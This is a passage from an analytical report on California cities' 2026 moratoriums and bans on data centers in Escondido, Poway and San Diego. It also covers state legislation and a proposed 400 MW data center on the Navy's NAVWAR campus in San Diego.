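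These rates will matter in San Diego because the commission regulates SDG&E. They probably won't apply in Imperial County, where the Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency whose elected board sets its rates, supplies the electricity.

SB 978 would have gone further in some ways. According to CalMatters' *SB 978* (2026), the bill first covered any facility needing at least 75 MW, but a March amendment limited it to data centers. An earlier draft limited backup power to solar, wind and batteries, which would have ruled out diesel generators at the largest sites. The final version dropped that restriction but kept requirements for construction workers' wages and training. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 14, ending its progress for the session.

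SB 1168 survived in a weaker form. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February as a surcharge on large data centers (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Bill calls for California data centers to shoulder more energy costs*). By the end of August, it instead directed the utilities commission to examine data centers' effects, according to KTVU. That review need not lead to a charge, although Maxwell groups the bill with the two that require new rates.

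AB 1577 gives local planners some of the information that San Diego County lacked. A developer seeking a discretionary permit must estimate the data center's annual electricity use, its on-site generation and its noise at the loudest point on the property line. Once open, the data center must report annually to the Energy Commission, including its fuel use and power usage effectiveness (total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment). The Monterey Park plans implied a ratio of about 1.4 at full load.

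The law applies only to data centers of at least 10 MW (GovBuddy, *AB 1577*, 2026). Staff estimated that the roughly 20 data centers in the San Diego region draw 25 MW in total, so at most two could be that large. The law also restricts what officials may disclose about a specific customer's energy use, so a city may receive figures it can't share with residents. However, environmental reviews often make similar figures public.

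SB 887 deals most directly with the dispute in Imperial County. Padilla's office said the bill would "clarify data centers are not ministerial projects" exempt from CEQA. Heber Public Utility District's *Senate Bill 887* (2026), a letter from a small utility in the county, supported the bill partly for that reason. Both statements support reading the law to cover by-right projects, but the final text doesn't include "ministerial," and a court would give that text more weight than the author's description.

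To qualify for the law's faster route for lawsuits, a data center must have enough zero-carbon storage to meet its full peak demand for four hours, and it must run entirely on zero-carbon electricity within five years of opening. A 300 MW project would need 1,200 megawatt-hours of storage, nearly five times the capacity of a 250 megawatt-hour grid battery. In San Diego County, using batteries to qualify would bring back the fire risk that worried Supervisor Desmond.

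### Did slow state action drive the cities?

The headline on the October count said cities acted "after state regulations don't scale up fast enough." The timing partly supports this. A California council can adopt an urgency ordinance in one evening, while most of the laws Newsom signed in September don't take effect until January 2027. The utilities commission also has more work to do on the new electricity rates. As late as September 2, Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026) warned that Newsom might veto the bills.

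The claim fits Imperial County best. If SB 887 had been in force in April, residents would have had a much stronger case for the environmental review they were demanding, and the supervisors might not have needed a moratorium. The claim fits Monterey Park poorly because residents there didn't want a data center near their homes and park, and none of the seven laws would have kept it out. StratCap could have disclosed its water use, paid for its grid connection, completed an environmental review and still asked to build on the same site.

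State water rules might have eased some of the Coachella council's concerns, but the council also thought that AI data centers were the wrong use of the city's land, a judgment the state leaves to local governments. San Diego's council adopted its moratorium five weeks after Newsom signed the bills, which also suggests that state action alone wouldn't have satisfied the cities.

There is at least as much evidence that local opposition pushed the state to act. In May, Newsom called the effect on electricity bills a "legit issue" but said that "the tech genie is not going to go back in the bottle," GovTech reported. In September he signed a water disclosure requirement like the one he had vetoed a year earlier. KQED's *Newsom Signs New Restrictions on Data Center Development* notes that opposition had intensified between the two decisions, as local governments across California considered bans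 and moratoriums.

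## Escondido's moratorium and Poway's ban (August to November 2026)

Monterey Park, Coachella and Imperial County each restricted data centers after a developer had picked a site. Escondido and Poway, two inland cities in San Diego County, acted before a developer had picked one there. Escondido, with about 150,000 residents, paused data centers on August 26. Poway, with about 48,000, gave a permanent ban its first approval on September 15. Neither city had heard from a developer when it took up the issue, so both councils were reacting to events elsewhere.

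### Escondido's 45 days

Escondido's council voted 5-0 for the moratorium. It covers new data centers and expansions of existing ones, according to Govly's *Escondido City Council Meeting* (2026), a brief summary from a government procurement service. The summary lists electricity use, water use, noise and land use as the concerns for staff to research. The council also agreed to consider state data center legislation later. The Legislature passed its main data center bills five days after the vote.

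City officials described the pause as a matter of public health and safety, as the law on urgency ordinances requires. They wanted time to write rules for data centers and "other high-intensity computing uses," Puterski reported. That phrase presumably includes cryptocurrency mining, which needs similar buildings and makes similar noise.

Before the vote, Mayor Dane White left open whether Escondido wanted data centers at all, and Councilmember Joe Garcia wanted the city to be proactive, according to Kim (2026), in *Escondido City Council to vote on data center moratorium*.

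Garrett Smith, the senior planner who said the city had no applications or inquiries, told the council that 45 days would be "sufficient time" to research the effects, consult the community and look into drafting rules. That estimate was optimistic, since he also mentioned possible changes to the city's general plan, which usually take much longer. He said the council could extend the moratorium twice, by about 10 months and then by 12.

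Staff were due to report back on October 10. That was a Saturday and the 45th day after the vote, so it was more likely the moratorium's expiry date than a council meeting date. Unless at least four of the five council members had voted to extend it, the moratorium ended then, and Escondido's ordinary zoning rules have applied to data centers since. It is unclear whether they did, or whether staff had drafted any rules by then. A first extension would last until late August 2027 and a second until late August 2028.

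Palm Springs adopted a 45-day moratorium on the same night as Escondido, so it faced the same deadline. On September 30, its council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium (Avila, 2026, *Palm Springs City Council approves extending data center moratorium*). The extension added 22 months and 15 days, for a total of two years (Ramirez, 2026, *Palm Springs Extends Data Center Moratorium To 2 Years*).

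Smith described two shorter extensions, which suggests that Escondido had skipped the early notice and hearing required for the longer one. If so, the city would need two more votes to reach the same two years. The extra vote creates more work for staff, but it also requires the council to justify the second year separately.

### What Escondido did about batteries

Escondido had used the same kind of ordinance two years earlier. In September 2024, a fire at an SDG&E battery storage facility in the city forced hundreds of people to evacuate. On October 9, the council adopted an urgency ordinance against new commercial battery storage. According to the city's *10-Day Report Regarding Measures Taken to Alleviate Conditions*, the city could not approve or issue a use permit, variance, building permit, business license or any other entitlement for such a project.

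The council later extended the battery moratorium with the City of Escondido's *Ordinance No. 2025-06R* (2025), which names an applicant, Escondido Energy Center, LLC. For batteries, the city could point to a recent fire and a company's application. In August 2026 it had no data center applicant and no comparable local accident involving a data center, so its claim of an immediate threat was much weaker.

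Escondido lifted its battery storage moratorium about two years after the fire, allowing construction after it passed new safety rules, according to ABC 10News' *Escondido lifts battery storage moratorium, adds safety rules amid resident concerns*. Some residents and safety advocates, including J.P. Theberge, the director of a battery safety group, said the rules were too weak. Theberge also spoke up about data centers in industrial zones before the August vote.

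The city's handling of battery storage is the best available guide to where the data center pause might lead. If the council follows the same course, it will need far more than 45 days, and data centers will eventually be legal in some places under conditions that some neighbors dislike. But battery storage helps California use more solar power and prevent blackouts, so a city has public reasons to accept it that don't apply to most data centers. The mayor's doubts also make a ban more likely than it was for batteries.

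### Poway goes straight to a ban

The Poway council's work on the issue began in July, when Mayor Steve Vaus and Councilmember Anita Edmondson recommended in a letter that the city ban standalone AI data centers instead of regulating them. Vaus said that no company had approached the city about building one and that he wanted the ban in place before one did, Goldwasser reported in *Poway mayor pushes to ban AI data centers*. "We don't want a business that's going to decimate the city," Vaus said.

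Vaus argued that one good-sized data center would use as much energy as all of Poway's homes and would push up the cost of electricity. The first claim is reasonable. Poway has about 17,000 homes, and at the Seattle ratio, a data center of about 21 MW would use as much energy as they do. Many new data centers are much larger.

The second claim is weaker, because a large data center can also lower rates. If one did raise them, Poway residents would pay more even if it were built elsewhere in SDG&E's territory, so a ban in Poway alone can't protect them.

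On July 21 the council told staff to draft the ban. The fullest account of the debate is an automated meeting summary, GatherGov's *Poway, California Development News* (2026). Council members considered both a moratorium and a ban. They stressed that Poway had little commercial and industrial land and should save it for businesses that offered high-paying jobs and more benefit to the community, though they acknowledged that some data centers could use water efficiently. Some speakers strongly supported a ban, but at least one asked for more study that would distinguish between types of data center and consider the economic benefits.

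The argument about land is the best reason for Poway's decision because it is local and within the council's power. The Virginia legislature estimates that a 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 permanent workers, or one per 5,000 square feet. A manufacturer with a fairly roomy 1,000 square feet per worker would employ 250 people in the same space. The argument assumes that another employer wants the land, and it is weaker if the site would otherwise stand empty for years.

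By September, Poway's official case for a ban covered much more than land. In KPBS's *Poway City Council to consider AI data center ban* (2026), officials cite "increasing evidence" that data centers use a lot of water and electricity, as well as strain on infrastructure, higher utility rates, air quality, noise and fire risk. San Diego County staff had studied most of these effects, but the county's forecast was for small data centers, and Poway's list fits large ones.

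Poway's city council approved the ordinance unanimously on September 15, but news reports described the vote differently. Times of San Diego reported in its headline that the council had voted to ban AI data centers, but called the vote a first step in the article. Goldwasser (2026) wrote more accurately in *Poway moves closer to banning standalone data centers with another unanimous vote* that the council had "advanced" the ordinance. A California city normally votes on an ordinary ordinance twice, first to introduce it and then, at least five days later, to adopt it. The ordinance takes effect 30 days after the second vote.

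Poway's council usually meets on the first and third Tuesdays of the month. If it held the second vote at the next such meeting, on October 6, the ban took effect around November 5, but it is unclear whether the vote took place that night.

### What "standalone" leaves out

The reported wording of the ban changed between July and September. GatherGov reported that the council asked in July for an ordinance against "standalone commercial data centers." In September, Times of San Diego described a ban on standalone data centers built by "third-party artificial intelligence companies." The second description is narrower, which would matter to a developer.

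"Standalone" normally means the data center is the main use of the site, so an engineering company in Poway could presumably keep a server room in its own building. "Third-party" suggests the ban targets companies that process data for others. A large local employer such as General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, which builds drones in Poway, would then have a good argument that even a separate building for its own servers was legal.

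The reference to AI is the hardest part to enforce. A data center landlord may rent space to a bank one year and an AI company the next, and the same GPUs can train a language model or run a weather forecast. Inspectors can see cooling equipment and generators from the street, but they can't easily see what the chips are being used for. If the ordinance depends on that use, an operator could call its building a cloud storage center to avoid the restriction. The city avoids this problem if the ordinance covers all standalone commercial data centers, as the July instruction did.

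Coachella's ban distinguishes data centers from ordinary server rooms more clearly. It prohibits data centers in every zoning district but exempts "incidental accessory server rooms" that belong to an otherwise permitted business, The Riverside Record reported. The word "incidental" limits the exemption to servers that are a minor part of the site, so it would not cover a 50 MW computing hall at an ordinary factory, whoever owned the hall.

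A size limit would match the harms better than any of these descriptions. A data center makes the same noise and draws the same power whether it serves its owner or paying customers. San Diego County's threshold of 1,000 servers and the 10 MW threshold in the state's energy reporting law are also easier to check than whether a company counts as an AI company.

### The same 50 MW project in both cities

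A standalone 50 MW data center built in an industrial park and rented to AI companies would consume about 130 acre-feet of water a year on site if it matched the 2023 national average, though the cooling method could change that greatly. It would be about the size of the data center planned in Monterey Park.

During Escondido's moratorium, the developer could apply and staff could study the plans, but the city couldn't approve them. The project would have to follow the permanent rules the council later adopted. Those rules might require a minimum distance from homes, a noise limit at the property line or recycled water for cooling, or they might ban the project. Until the council adopted them, the developer would have to pay to hold the land without knowing what the rules would be.

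A delay of up to two years could end the project, because AI companies want computing capacity quickly and a developer who can't promise an opening date may lose a tenant to another region. A long moratorium therefore affects data center developers much as a ban would while it lasts.

Once Poway's ban was in effect, waiting would not get the developer a permit. California law doesn't let a city use a variance, an exception for an unusual property, to allow a use that its zoning prohibits. The developer would have to persuade the council to change the ordinance, win a ballot measure or have a court strike the ban down.

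The voting rules make Poway's ban harder to end than Escondido's moratorium. Repealing the ban would take the votes of three of Poway's five council members, while two of Escondido's five can end the moratorium by refusing to extend it.

If a manufacturer built the same 50 MW facility for its own use, Escondido's moratorium would probably still stop it, since a facility that size is a data center by any usual definition. Poway's ban might not stop it if the ban covers only third-party companies, even though the generators, cooling fans and power demand would be the same as in the developer's project.

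### Acting before anyone applies

Supporters of early action can point to the local governments that waited. Developers threatened to sue Monterey Park and Imperial County, and Coachella had to end a utility agreement with its developer. Poway had made no such promises, and no company had publicly announced a data center there. A ban at that stage gives developers fair warning and the city less reason to worry about a lawsuit from someone who has already spent millions of dollars.

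It also avoids a problem Monterey Park residents complained about, which was hearing of the project late. A developer can spend months talking to city staff, landowners and the utility before the public learns of a project. By then some officials may already favor it, and opponents have to change those officials' minds instead of helping to write the rules.

But a city usually has more time than this argument implies, because an application alone rarely gives a developer a vested right. The city can still change its rules after an application arrives. In October, the San Diego City Council adopted its moratorium about a week after a developer's idea for a data center near Old Town became an issue, according to KESQ. Unlike Escondido's council, it could also name a specific project when it explained the urgency.

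A city with no data center applicants has a stronger legal basis for a permanent ban than for a 45-day moratorium. The moratorium requires a finding of an immediate threat, which Poway did not need for its ban. After the Huntington Park decision, Escondido's finding is hard to defend because the city had not received even an inquiry.

Fresno, in California's Central Valley, faced the same choice in September, also with no applications or inquiries, and was more cautious. Some residents and advocacy groups asked for stronger protections, including an immediate ban. A representative of the city attorney's office replied that an emergency ordinance required an imminent threat to public health or safety, "not undefined potential activity," The Business Journal reported. The council declined to pass an emergency ban and told staff to prepare a zoning code change, which would go through environmental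 review and two commissions before returning for a vote.

Fresno's position seems more consistent with the law than Escondido's. Following it would leave the old rules in force for several months, but that is a small risk in a city where nobody has asked to build a data center. Poway accepted a similar delay. If its ban took effect in early November, that was about 15 weeks after the council first asked for it, and a developer would have struggled to get a permit and start substantial construction in that time.

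The economic case against acting early is that a city gives up tax revenue and jobs before it knows what a developer might offer. Suppose the 50 MW data center and its equipment had a taxable value of $1 billion, which may be low for a building full of AI chips. California's basic 1% property tax would bring in $10 million a year, most of it for schools, the county and other agencies. If Poway's share were 15%, the city would receive $1.5 million a year.

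The night it ordered the ban, Poway's council renewed a special tax for fire protection, which it expected to raise $658,000, GatherGov reported. The data center's $1.5 million would be more than twice that, or about 8% of the fire department's $18.7 million budget. The amount would shrink as the equipment lost value, unless the operator kept replacing it. Another business on the same land would also pay property tax, though probably less, because few industries put such expensive equipment in one building.

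Misty Spears, a councilwoman in San Antonio, Texas, made this case against a proposed moratorium there. In the City of San Antonio's *District 9 Councilwoman Opposes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), she says that a halt "sends a concerning message" and that the city could lose investment and well-paid jobs. She wanted the city to set standards for growth instead.

The argument is stronger in San Antonio than in Poway. San Antonio already has a large data center industry, so a moratorium there would stop real projects. The city also owns its electric utility, CPS Energy, which pays it a share of revenue, so the city budget benefits when a data center buys power. Poway gets its electricity from SDG&E, and if county staff were right to expect little data center growth, Poway's ban gave up very little revenue and prevented very little harm.

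Speakers who asked Poway for more study had a reasonable alternative. The city could have allowed data centers below a certain size, or only those that used little water and met a strict noise limit. But writing such rules takes expertise that a small city may have to hire, an expense that is hard to justify when nobody has applied. A ban is cheaper to write, and three council members can vote to allow a project later if a developer proposes one that is quiet, uses water efficiently, and brings in enough tax revenue.

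## A 400-megawatt data center proposed on Navy land (October 2026)

Escondido and Poway had no known data center developer when they acted, but the City of San Diego learned in October that a developer was considering land the city doesn't control. The site is the Navy's Old Town Campus, a 70.3-acre property near Interstate 5 that houses the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), which supplies the Navy's communications and cybersecurity systems. News reports place the campus in Old Town, the Midway District or downtown, but they all refer to the same property.

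### New offices in exchange for land

The campus began as a bomber factory in 1942, according to CoStar News' *Navy selects developers for what would be among San Diego's largest ever* (2024). GlobeSt's *Developers, Navy Unveil Plans for 20M SF Redo in San Diego* (2024) reports that the Navy has owned it since the mid-1990s and that about 5,000 employees and contractors work for the commands in its two wartime hangars.

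The Navy wants to replace its outdated offices, laboratories and warehouses without paying for the construction, so in November 2022 it invited proposals from developers. The winner would first build the new NAVWAR facilities, and in return would get a long-term lease on the rest of the land. The new facilities would take up only a small part of the campus, leaving about 60 acres for private development, according to *‘Monstrosity,’ ‘trash,’ ‘irreversible harm’* (Sitton, 2026). In June 2026, a Navy representative told a local planning group that the lease could run for 99 years, according to *NAVWAR facility in Old Town* (Times of San Diego, 2026).

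In January 2024 the Navy chose Edgemoor Infrastructure & Real Estate, a Virginia firm, and Manchester Financial Group, of San Diego, as equal partners for the Old Town site. The selection opened exclusive negotiations but did not grant a lease. The Navy also said in its announcement that it would keep studying a smaller project, limited to new NAVWAR buildings and paid for with ordinary military construction money. Manchester Financial, once run by the developer and former San Diego Union-Tribune owner Doug Manchester, had leased Navy land downtown in 2006 and built a new Navy administration building there.

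San Diegans had good reason to expect homes on the site. In May 2021 the Navy published a draft environmental study that considered up to 10,000 homes, along with offices and shops. It paused the study while it looked for a developer, according to Axios' *Navy picks Manchester (again) for NAVWAR project* (2024). In July 2024 the Navy described the private part of the project as housing, retail and commercial buildings, and possibly a transit center. But the study did not commit the Navy to that many homes, and "commercial" could include a data center.

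The city had reasons to want the deal to succeed. The Navy reported that NAVWAR awarded $1.74 billion in contracts in San Diego in fiscal year 2022. Mayor Todd Gloria supported the redevelopment before the data center became an issue, and the Navy quoted him as promising to do "whatever it takes" to help the process along.

### What the public records revealed

On October 15, the nonprofit news site Voice of San Diego published Elmer's *Manchester Group Pitches Massive Data Center at NAVWAR Site* (2026). Elmer had obtained public records showing that Manchester's firm had been talking to San Diego energy utilities about a 400 MW data center on the campus. SDG&E was presumably one of them, since it owns the local power lines and would have to connect the data center. *San Diego lawmakers oppose data center concept at NAVWAR campus* (Bowen, 2026) reports that the development team acknowledged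 on October 16 that it was considering a data center.

Data center developers talk to a utility early because they need to know how much power is available, when, and at what price before spending much on designs. The talks therefore show that the company was serious enough to ask about a specific amount of power, but not that it had a tenant, a finished design or the Navy's consent.

Before construction could begin, the Navy would have to finish its environmental impact statement, the detailed study that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires for major federal projects, and then issue a formal decision. It would also have to agree on a lease with the developers. The Navy will use site details from Manchester and Edgemoor in its environmental analysis, according to its project website, *NAVWAR Navy OTC Revitalization*. If the companies still want a data center, the study should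 give the public its first detailed figures on power, noise and exhaust.

SDG&E would need to do its own studies. A development on city land in San Jose is further along. GovTech reported that Pacific Gas and Electric had already committed to supply 250 MW for its first phase, but said it would still need load and system impact studies after the developer signed with the city. Only those studies would establish what equipment the utility had to build.

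### Why a developer might want one here

The terms of the trade help explain the interest in a data center. Manchester and Edgemoor would have to pay for the Navy's buildings before earning much from the rest of the land, so they have a strong incentive to find a lucrative use for it.

If they built 10,000 apartments and rented them for an average of $3,000 a month, they would collect $360 million a year before expenses. A 400 MW data center with the same proportions as the one planned in Monterey Park would have about 290 MW for computing equipment. At $130 per kilowatt per month, a plausible price for a very large tenant, it would bring in about $450 million a year from a fraction of the land. A long lease with a big technology company would also make it easier to borrow money for the Navy's offices.

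The plan's main weakness is the price of electricity. At full load, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $35 million a year to the data center's power bill. If SDG&E charged 10 cents more than a utility in a competing region, the tenant would pay an extra $350 million a year, equal to most of a year's rent. That could end the proposal even if the city and the Navy approved it.

The timing is also awkward because a tenant would have to wait for the federal study, the lease and the Navy's own buildings.

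### How much electricity 400 MW is

A data center that drew 400 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 3.5 million megawatt-hours. Few data centers run at full load all the time. At an average load of 70%, it would use about 2.5 million.

SDG&E's record peak demand is about 4,900 MW, and it delivers roughly 17 million megawatt-hours a year. The data center could add about 8% to the peak but 21% to annual deliveries. The second share is much larger because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while SDG&E's existing customers draw only about 1,900 MW on average.

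| Comparison | Size | The 400 MW data center |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 homes, at the Seattle ratio | 12 MW | 33 times as much |
| All existing data centers in the region | 25 MW | 16 times as much |
| Monterey Park project | 49.9 MW | 8 times as much |
| Imperial County project | 300 or 330 MW | 1.2 to 1.3 times as much |
| SDG&E's record peak | 4,900 MW | 8% |
| SDG&E's annual deliveries | 17 million megawatt-hours | 21% at full load |

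Voice of San Diego's *Data Center Pitched for Downtown San Diego* (2026) describes the project as what could be California's largest AI data center, and the comparison with Imperial County supports that description. It is unclear whether the 400 MW includes cooling. If it covers only the computing equipment, the total would be about 550 MW at the Monterey Park ratio.

Steady demand can help the grid. On a sunny spring afternoon, California often has more solar power than it can use, and a data center could take some of the surplus. But on hot September evenings, solar output drops while air conditioners are still running. The data center would still need its full 400 MW, so someone would have to contract for that much additional generating capacity, plus a reserve.

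### What SDG&E would have to build

Supplying the 10,000 homes in the Navy's study would be fairly routine for a utility. A typical neighborhood circuit carries around 10 MW, so a few circuits from a local substation could serve them, even at peak evening demand. A 400 MW data center would need about 40 such circuits, which is impractical, so SDG&E would have to connect it directly to the high-voltage transmission network.

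A 400 MW load draws about 1,000 amps at 230 kilovolts, a common transmission voltage. One line can carry that, but the utility would normally want two so that a single failure wouldn't shut down the data center. The site would need its own substation to reduce the voltage. Three transformers of about 200 MW each would let the data center keep running at full load if one broke. Utilities often wait years for transformers of that size.

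Those costs are fairly easy to assign to the data center, because the equipment would serve nobody else. The costs of upgrades farther away are harder to assign. San Diego is in a corner of the western grid and gets much of its imported power over two 500-kilovolt lines from the east. In September 2011, a section of one of them failed in Arizona and set off a blackout across all of SDG&E's territory. If another 400 MW of demand left too little margin for such a failure, the region could need a new transmission line or more power plants and batteries near the city.

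A new transmission line would be a hard test of SB 886, the new state law on charging data centers for grid upgrades. Other customers would also benefit from the line, so the data center's owner could reasonably argue that they should share its cost.

### Housing was the first objection

Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat whose district includes parts of San Diego, held a press conference across the street from the campus on October 16, the day after the first report. On October 22, residents joined city and state officials at a rally against the data center (Letoi, 2026, *Community rallies against data center being considered in Midway District*). Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera was among the speakers. Elected officials called for a pause, and the City Council adopted its moratorium five days later.

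"This is a bait and switch," said Representative Sara Jacobs, another San Diego Democrat. She argued that the city was promised homes, amenities and parks but could instead get the state's largest data center (Horton, 2026, *San Diego congressional Democrats vow legislation to block NAVWAR data center*).

The developers had already replied to this complaint on October 20, saying that housing would be a "major part" of the project but that a data center was still possible, as Elmer reported in *Manchester Group Promises Housing Will Be ‘Major Part’ of NAVWAR Development* (2026).

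The site probably has room for both. A 400 MW data center would need between 1.2 million and 2 million square feet, based on the ratios of floor space to power in the Monterey Park and Imperial County projects. The redevelopment plan that GlobeSt described in 2024 covered 20 million square feet. A four-story data center of that size would cover about 7 to 12 acres, and the substation, generators and cooling equipment might bring the total to between 10 and 20 acres.

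That would leave 40 to 50 of the 60 acres. At a density of 10,000 homes per 60 acres, the remaining land would hold about 6,700 to 8,300 homes, and taller buildings could make up the difference. Jacobs's "instead" is therefore too strong about what the land allows, but her suspicion is understandable. "Major part" could mean 2,000 homes or 8,000, and once a data center was paying for the Navy's offices, the developers would have less financial need to build the homes quickly.

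### Living next to it

Most very large data centers have few close neighbors. This one would be in the middle of a city, and thousands of people would live on the same property if the developers built the housing they promised.

The data center's roughly 112 diesel generators would probably run less often than generators in the backcountry, because SDG&E's wildfire shutoffs seldom reach the coast. But in a power failure at full load, they would burn about 28,000 gallons of diesel an hour, so a one-day supply would be close to 700,000 gallons. Even routine tests would expose people to more exhaust than tests at a remote site, because the exhaust would have less distance to disperse before reaching them.

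The data center would also release nearly all of its 400 MW as heat, more than the roughly 240 MW that the noon sun in summer delivers to 60 acres of ground. Wind from the bay would carry much of the heat away, and evaporative cooling would release some of it as water vapor. Still, the environmental study should model the heat's effect on nearby apartments, along with the noise of the fans or cooling towers needed to remove it.

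A developer can reduce some of these problems with better exhaust filters, quieter fans or more distance from the homes. Each option requires money or land, and the site is valuable because of its land.

### The missing supporters

It is unclear whether any union or business group has endorsed the data center. Construction unions have less reason to lobby for it than for most data centers, because the Navy's offices and thousands of apartments would also give their members years of work.

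Permanent jobs are a weak argument for the data center. At Virginia's staffing ratio, it would employ roughly 240 to 400 people, while about 5,000 people already work at the campus for NAVWAR and its sister command. A better argument is that the data center could pay for modern facilities that keep those 5,000 jobs in San Diego without federal construction money. Opponents of the data center who support the redevelopment, as Gloria does, need to explain how housing and ordinary commercial buildings would cover the same cost. They may well be able to, since the Navy attracted developers in 2022 with a plan that featured housing.

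### The Navy has not decided

Navy officials and the developers stressed in October that they had made no final decisions (Nieberg, 2026, *As Navy takes heat over San Diego data center pitch*). Their statements were consistent with the unfinished environmental study and let the Navy avoid taking a side.

The Navy doesn't seem to object in principle to data centers on its land. In September 2025 it was working with the energy company Ameresco and the data center developer CyrusOne on a 100 MW AI data center at Naval Air Station Lemoore, in California's Central Valley, according to SOFX's *Navy Plans AI Data Center at California Base* (2025). But Lemoore is surrounded mostly by farmland, and its project is a quarter the size of the 400 MW proposal.

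Peters wants some of the new homes to be for service members. The 2021 proposals included housing but no units for the military. He told Nieberg that active-duty personnel struggle to pay San Diego rents even with their housing allowances. Military housing providers in the area already have long waiting lists. The idea is sensible because the Navy would get housing for its personnel from the trade, so it, like the city, would have a reason to prefer homes. Developers would also have a dependable source of rent, though the allowances might support lower rents than the open market would.

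On October 29, Peters, Jacobs and the region's two other Democratic representatives, Juan Vargas and Mike Levin, said they would introduce a bill to block the data center unless local government consented. The dispute had changed little by November 20, when the public broadcaster KPBS republished Elmer's October article for Voice of San Diego, *Congress could give San Diego more say over proposed data center* (2026).

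As of early December, the Navy had not publicly approved the data center or ruled it out. It could also give up on private development and ask Congress to pay for a NAVWAR-only project, in which case the site might get neither the data center nor the homes.

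## San Diego's citywide moratorium (October to December 2026)

In response to the data center proposed for the Navy site, Mayor Todd Gloria signed an executive order on October 22, a week after the first news report about the project, and the San Diego City Council adopted a 45-day moratorium on October 27. Counted from that vote, the moratorium ends on December 11 unless the council extends it.

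### The mayor's order and the council's vote

Gloria posted a photo of himself signing the order on a Thursday morning, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Hall Pursues Temporary Data Center Ban, New Laws* (2026). Opponents of the data center held their rally the same day. KOGO's *Temporary Freeze On San Diego Data Centers* (2026) reported that the halt would need the council's approval and that city departments would then spend 180 days writing permanent rules on how and where data centers could operate.

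News outlets disagreed about what the order did. KPBS's headline, *Mayor Gloria signs moratorium on data centers in city* (2026), suggests that the pause began with the mayor's signature, while KOGO described the order as "calling for" one. KOGO's wording is probably more accurate. The mayor runs the city departments, including the one that issues building permits, but only the council can pass an ordinance. Gloria could therefore tell staff to start drafting rules but couldn't use an order to deny a landowner a permit that the municipal code entitled them to receive.

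The council voted unanimously on the moratorium on Tuesday, October 27, a day after KPBS had expected the council to take it up. All nine members are Democrats, as is Gloria, so the vote is weaker evidence of bipartisan agreement than the county supervisors' 5-0 votes, which included two Republicans.

### Which power the city used

It is unclear which law the ordinance cites. KPBS reported that after the vote, Gloria thanked the council for its "unanimous ratification" of the moratorium, which could mean he had used the mayor's emergency powers. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a local emergency that an official proclaims lasts no more than seven days unless the governing body ratifies it. The council voted five days after Gloria signed the order.

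But that act is meant for fires, floods, epidemics and similar dangers, and doesn't fit well with a data center that nobody has started to build. The 45-day limit suggests that the city instead used section 65858, the state law on temporary zoning moratoriums. Sitton reported that the council had options to renew the pause for another 20 months. Section 65858 allows slightly more, 22 months and 15 days, so the reported figure may be rounded or the city may have chosen a shorter maximum.

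If the city did use section 65858, it needed eight of the council's nine votes. A unanimous vote would have been enough if no more than one member was absent.

The harder requirement is the finding of a current and immediate threat. A 400 MW proposal gives San Diego limited support for that finding, which seems to put it in a better position than Escondido, which had no inquiries from developers. The support is limited because the statute requires a finding that approving more permits would result in the threat, and the federal government controls the use of the one site where anyone was known to want a large data center. Manchester's firm had also been talking to utilities, which comes before applying to the city. In the Huntington Park case, the court held that even repeated inquiries to the city itself were not enough.

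The city could reply that the Navy proposal changed what it knew about demand. Before October, San Diego's high electricity prices were a good reason to expect only small data centers. Once one developer had asked about 400 MW, another might ask for the same on land that the city does control. That possibility is a reasonable ground for writing rules quickly, but a court that followed the Huntington Park decision closely might not accept a prediction as an immediate threat.

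A court may never rule on the question. Manchester and Edgemoor have little reason to sue over an ordinance that may not apply to them, and a developer with land elsewhere in the city might prefer to wait and try to influence the permanent rules.

### What the moratorium covers

The moratorium applies to the "permitting, approval and development" of data centers within city limits, according to KESQ. That list doesn't include processing applications, which is consistent with the court decision against San Juan Capistrano. Developers could presumably still submit plans for staff to review, but the city couldn't approve them.

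It is unclear how the ordinance defines a data center or whether it exempts existing ones. Both points matter more in San Diego than in Poway or Escondido, because many of the region's employers in biotechnology, wireless technology and defense run their own servers. If the definition has no exception for equipment that supports another use, a hospital could need an exemption to enlarge its server room. The city could have used the primary-purpose test in SB 887 as a model.

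A size limit would have made the moratorium more precise. A pause on data centers of 10 MW or more, the threshold in the state's new energy reporting law, would have blocked any project like the Navy site proposal and left nearly all the existing centers unaffected.

Expansions are difficult to define because a data center can increase its power use without enlarging its building. An operator can replace old servers with GPUs that draw several times as much power in the same racks. The GPUs normally need no building permit, but the heavier electrical and cooling equipment they require often does. If the moratorium covers all data center permits, it could delay these upgrades, but it could also delay the replacement of a failing chiller. A carefully written ordinance would exempt repairs and limit increases in power. Escondido's moratorium covers expansions, but its effect on repairs is also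 unclear.

The city does not control some large computing sites within its limits. The University of California is generally exempt from local zoning when it uses its property for education and research, so the moratorium shouldn't stop UC San Diego from enlarging its supercomputer center in La Jolla.

### The December 11 deadline

Under Section 65858, the 45 days run from the date the council adopts the ordinance. The 45th day after October 27 is Friday, December 11. Counting from the mayor's order would end the pause on Sunday, December 6, but that order needed the council's approval, so it is unlikely to have started the 45 days.

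The city's written progress report was due by December 1. An extension also requires a public hearing, and cities generally must publish notice at least ten days in advance. The San Diego council usually meets on Mondays and Tuesdays, so its last regular chances to vote are December 7 and 8. Notice of a hearing on either date would have been due by November 27 or 28.

It is unclear whether the city issued the report or scheduled a hearing. No news outlet appears to have reported an extension or draft permanent rules by December 5. This is at most weak evidence that the city planned to let the moratorium lapse, since councils often wait until the last meeting before a deadline to approve an extension.

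Waiting past December 8 would be awkward because newly elected council members take office on December 10, and at least two of the nine seats will change hands because of term limits. The new members may well support the pause, but any two members could block an extension.

San Francisco acted earlier. Its supervisors voted on November 17 to extend October's 45-day pause by another ten months (Newman, 2026, *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months*).

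San Diego would probably have to extend its pause in two steps. A single long extension requires early notice, and the five days between the mayor's order and the council's vote were too short for that. The first extension would last until about October 26, 2027, and the second until about October 26, 2028.

A lapse would be hard to reverse, because the same Navy site proposal presumably wouldn't justify a second moratorium. It would do little practical damage at first, since a developer who applied on December 12 would still have to get a building permit and complete substantial construction to gain a vested right.

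A developer might use a vesting tentative map as a shortcut. This subdivision approval generally locks in the rules in force when the city accepts the application as complete, and it would mainly help a developer who planned to divide a large property. The city can guard against this by formally starting work on new rules and publishing notice before the application is complete.

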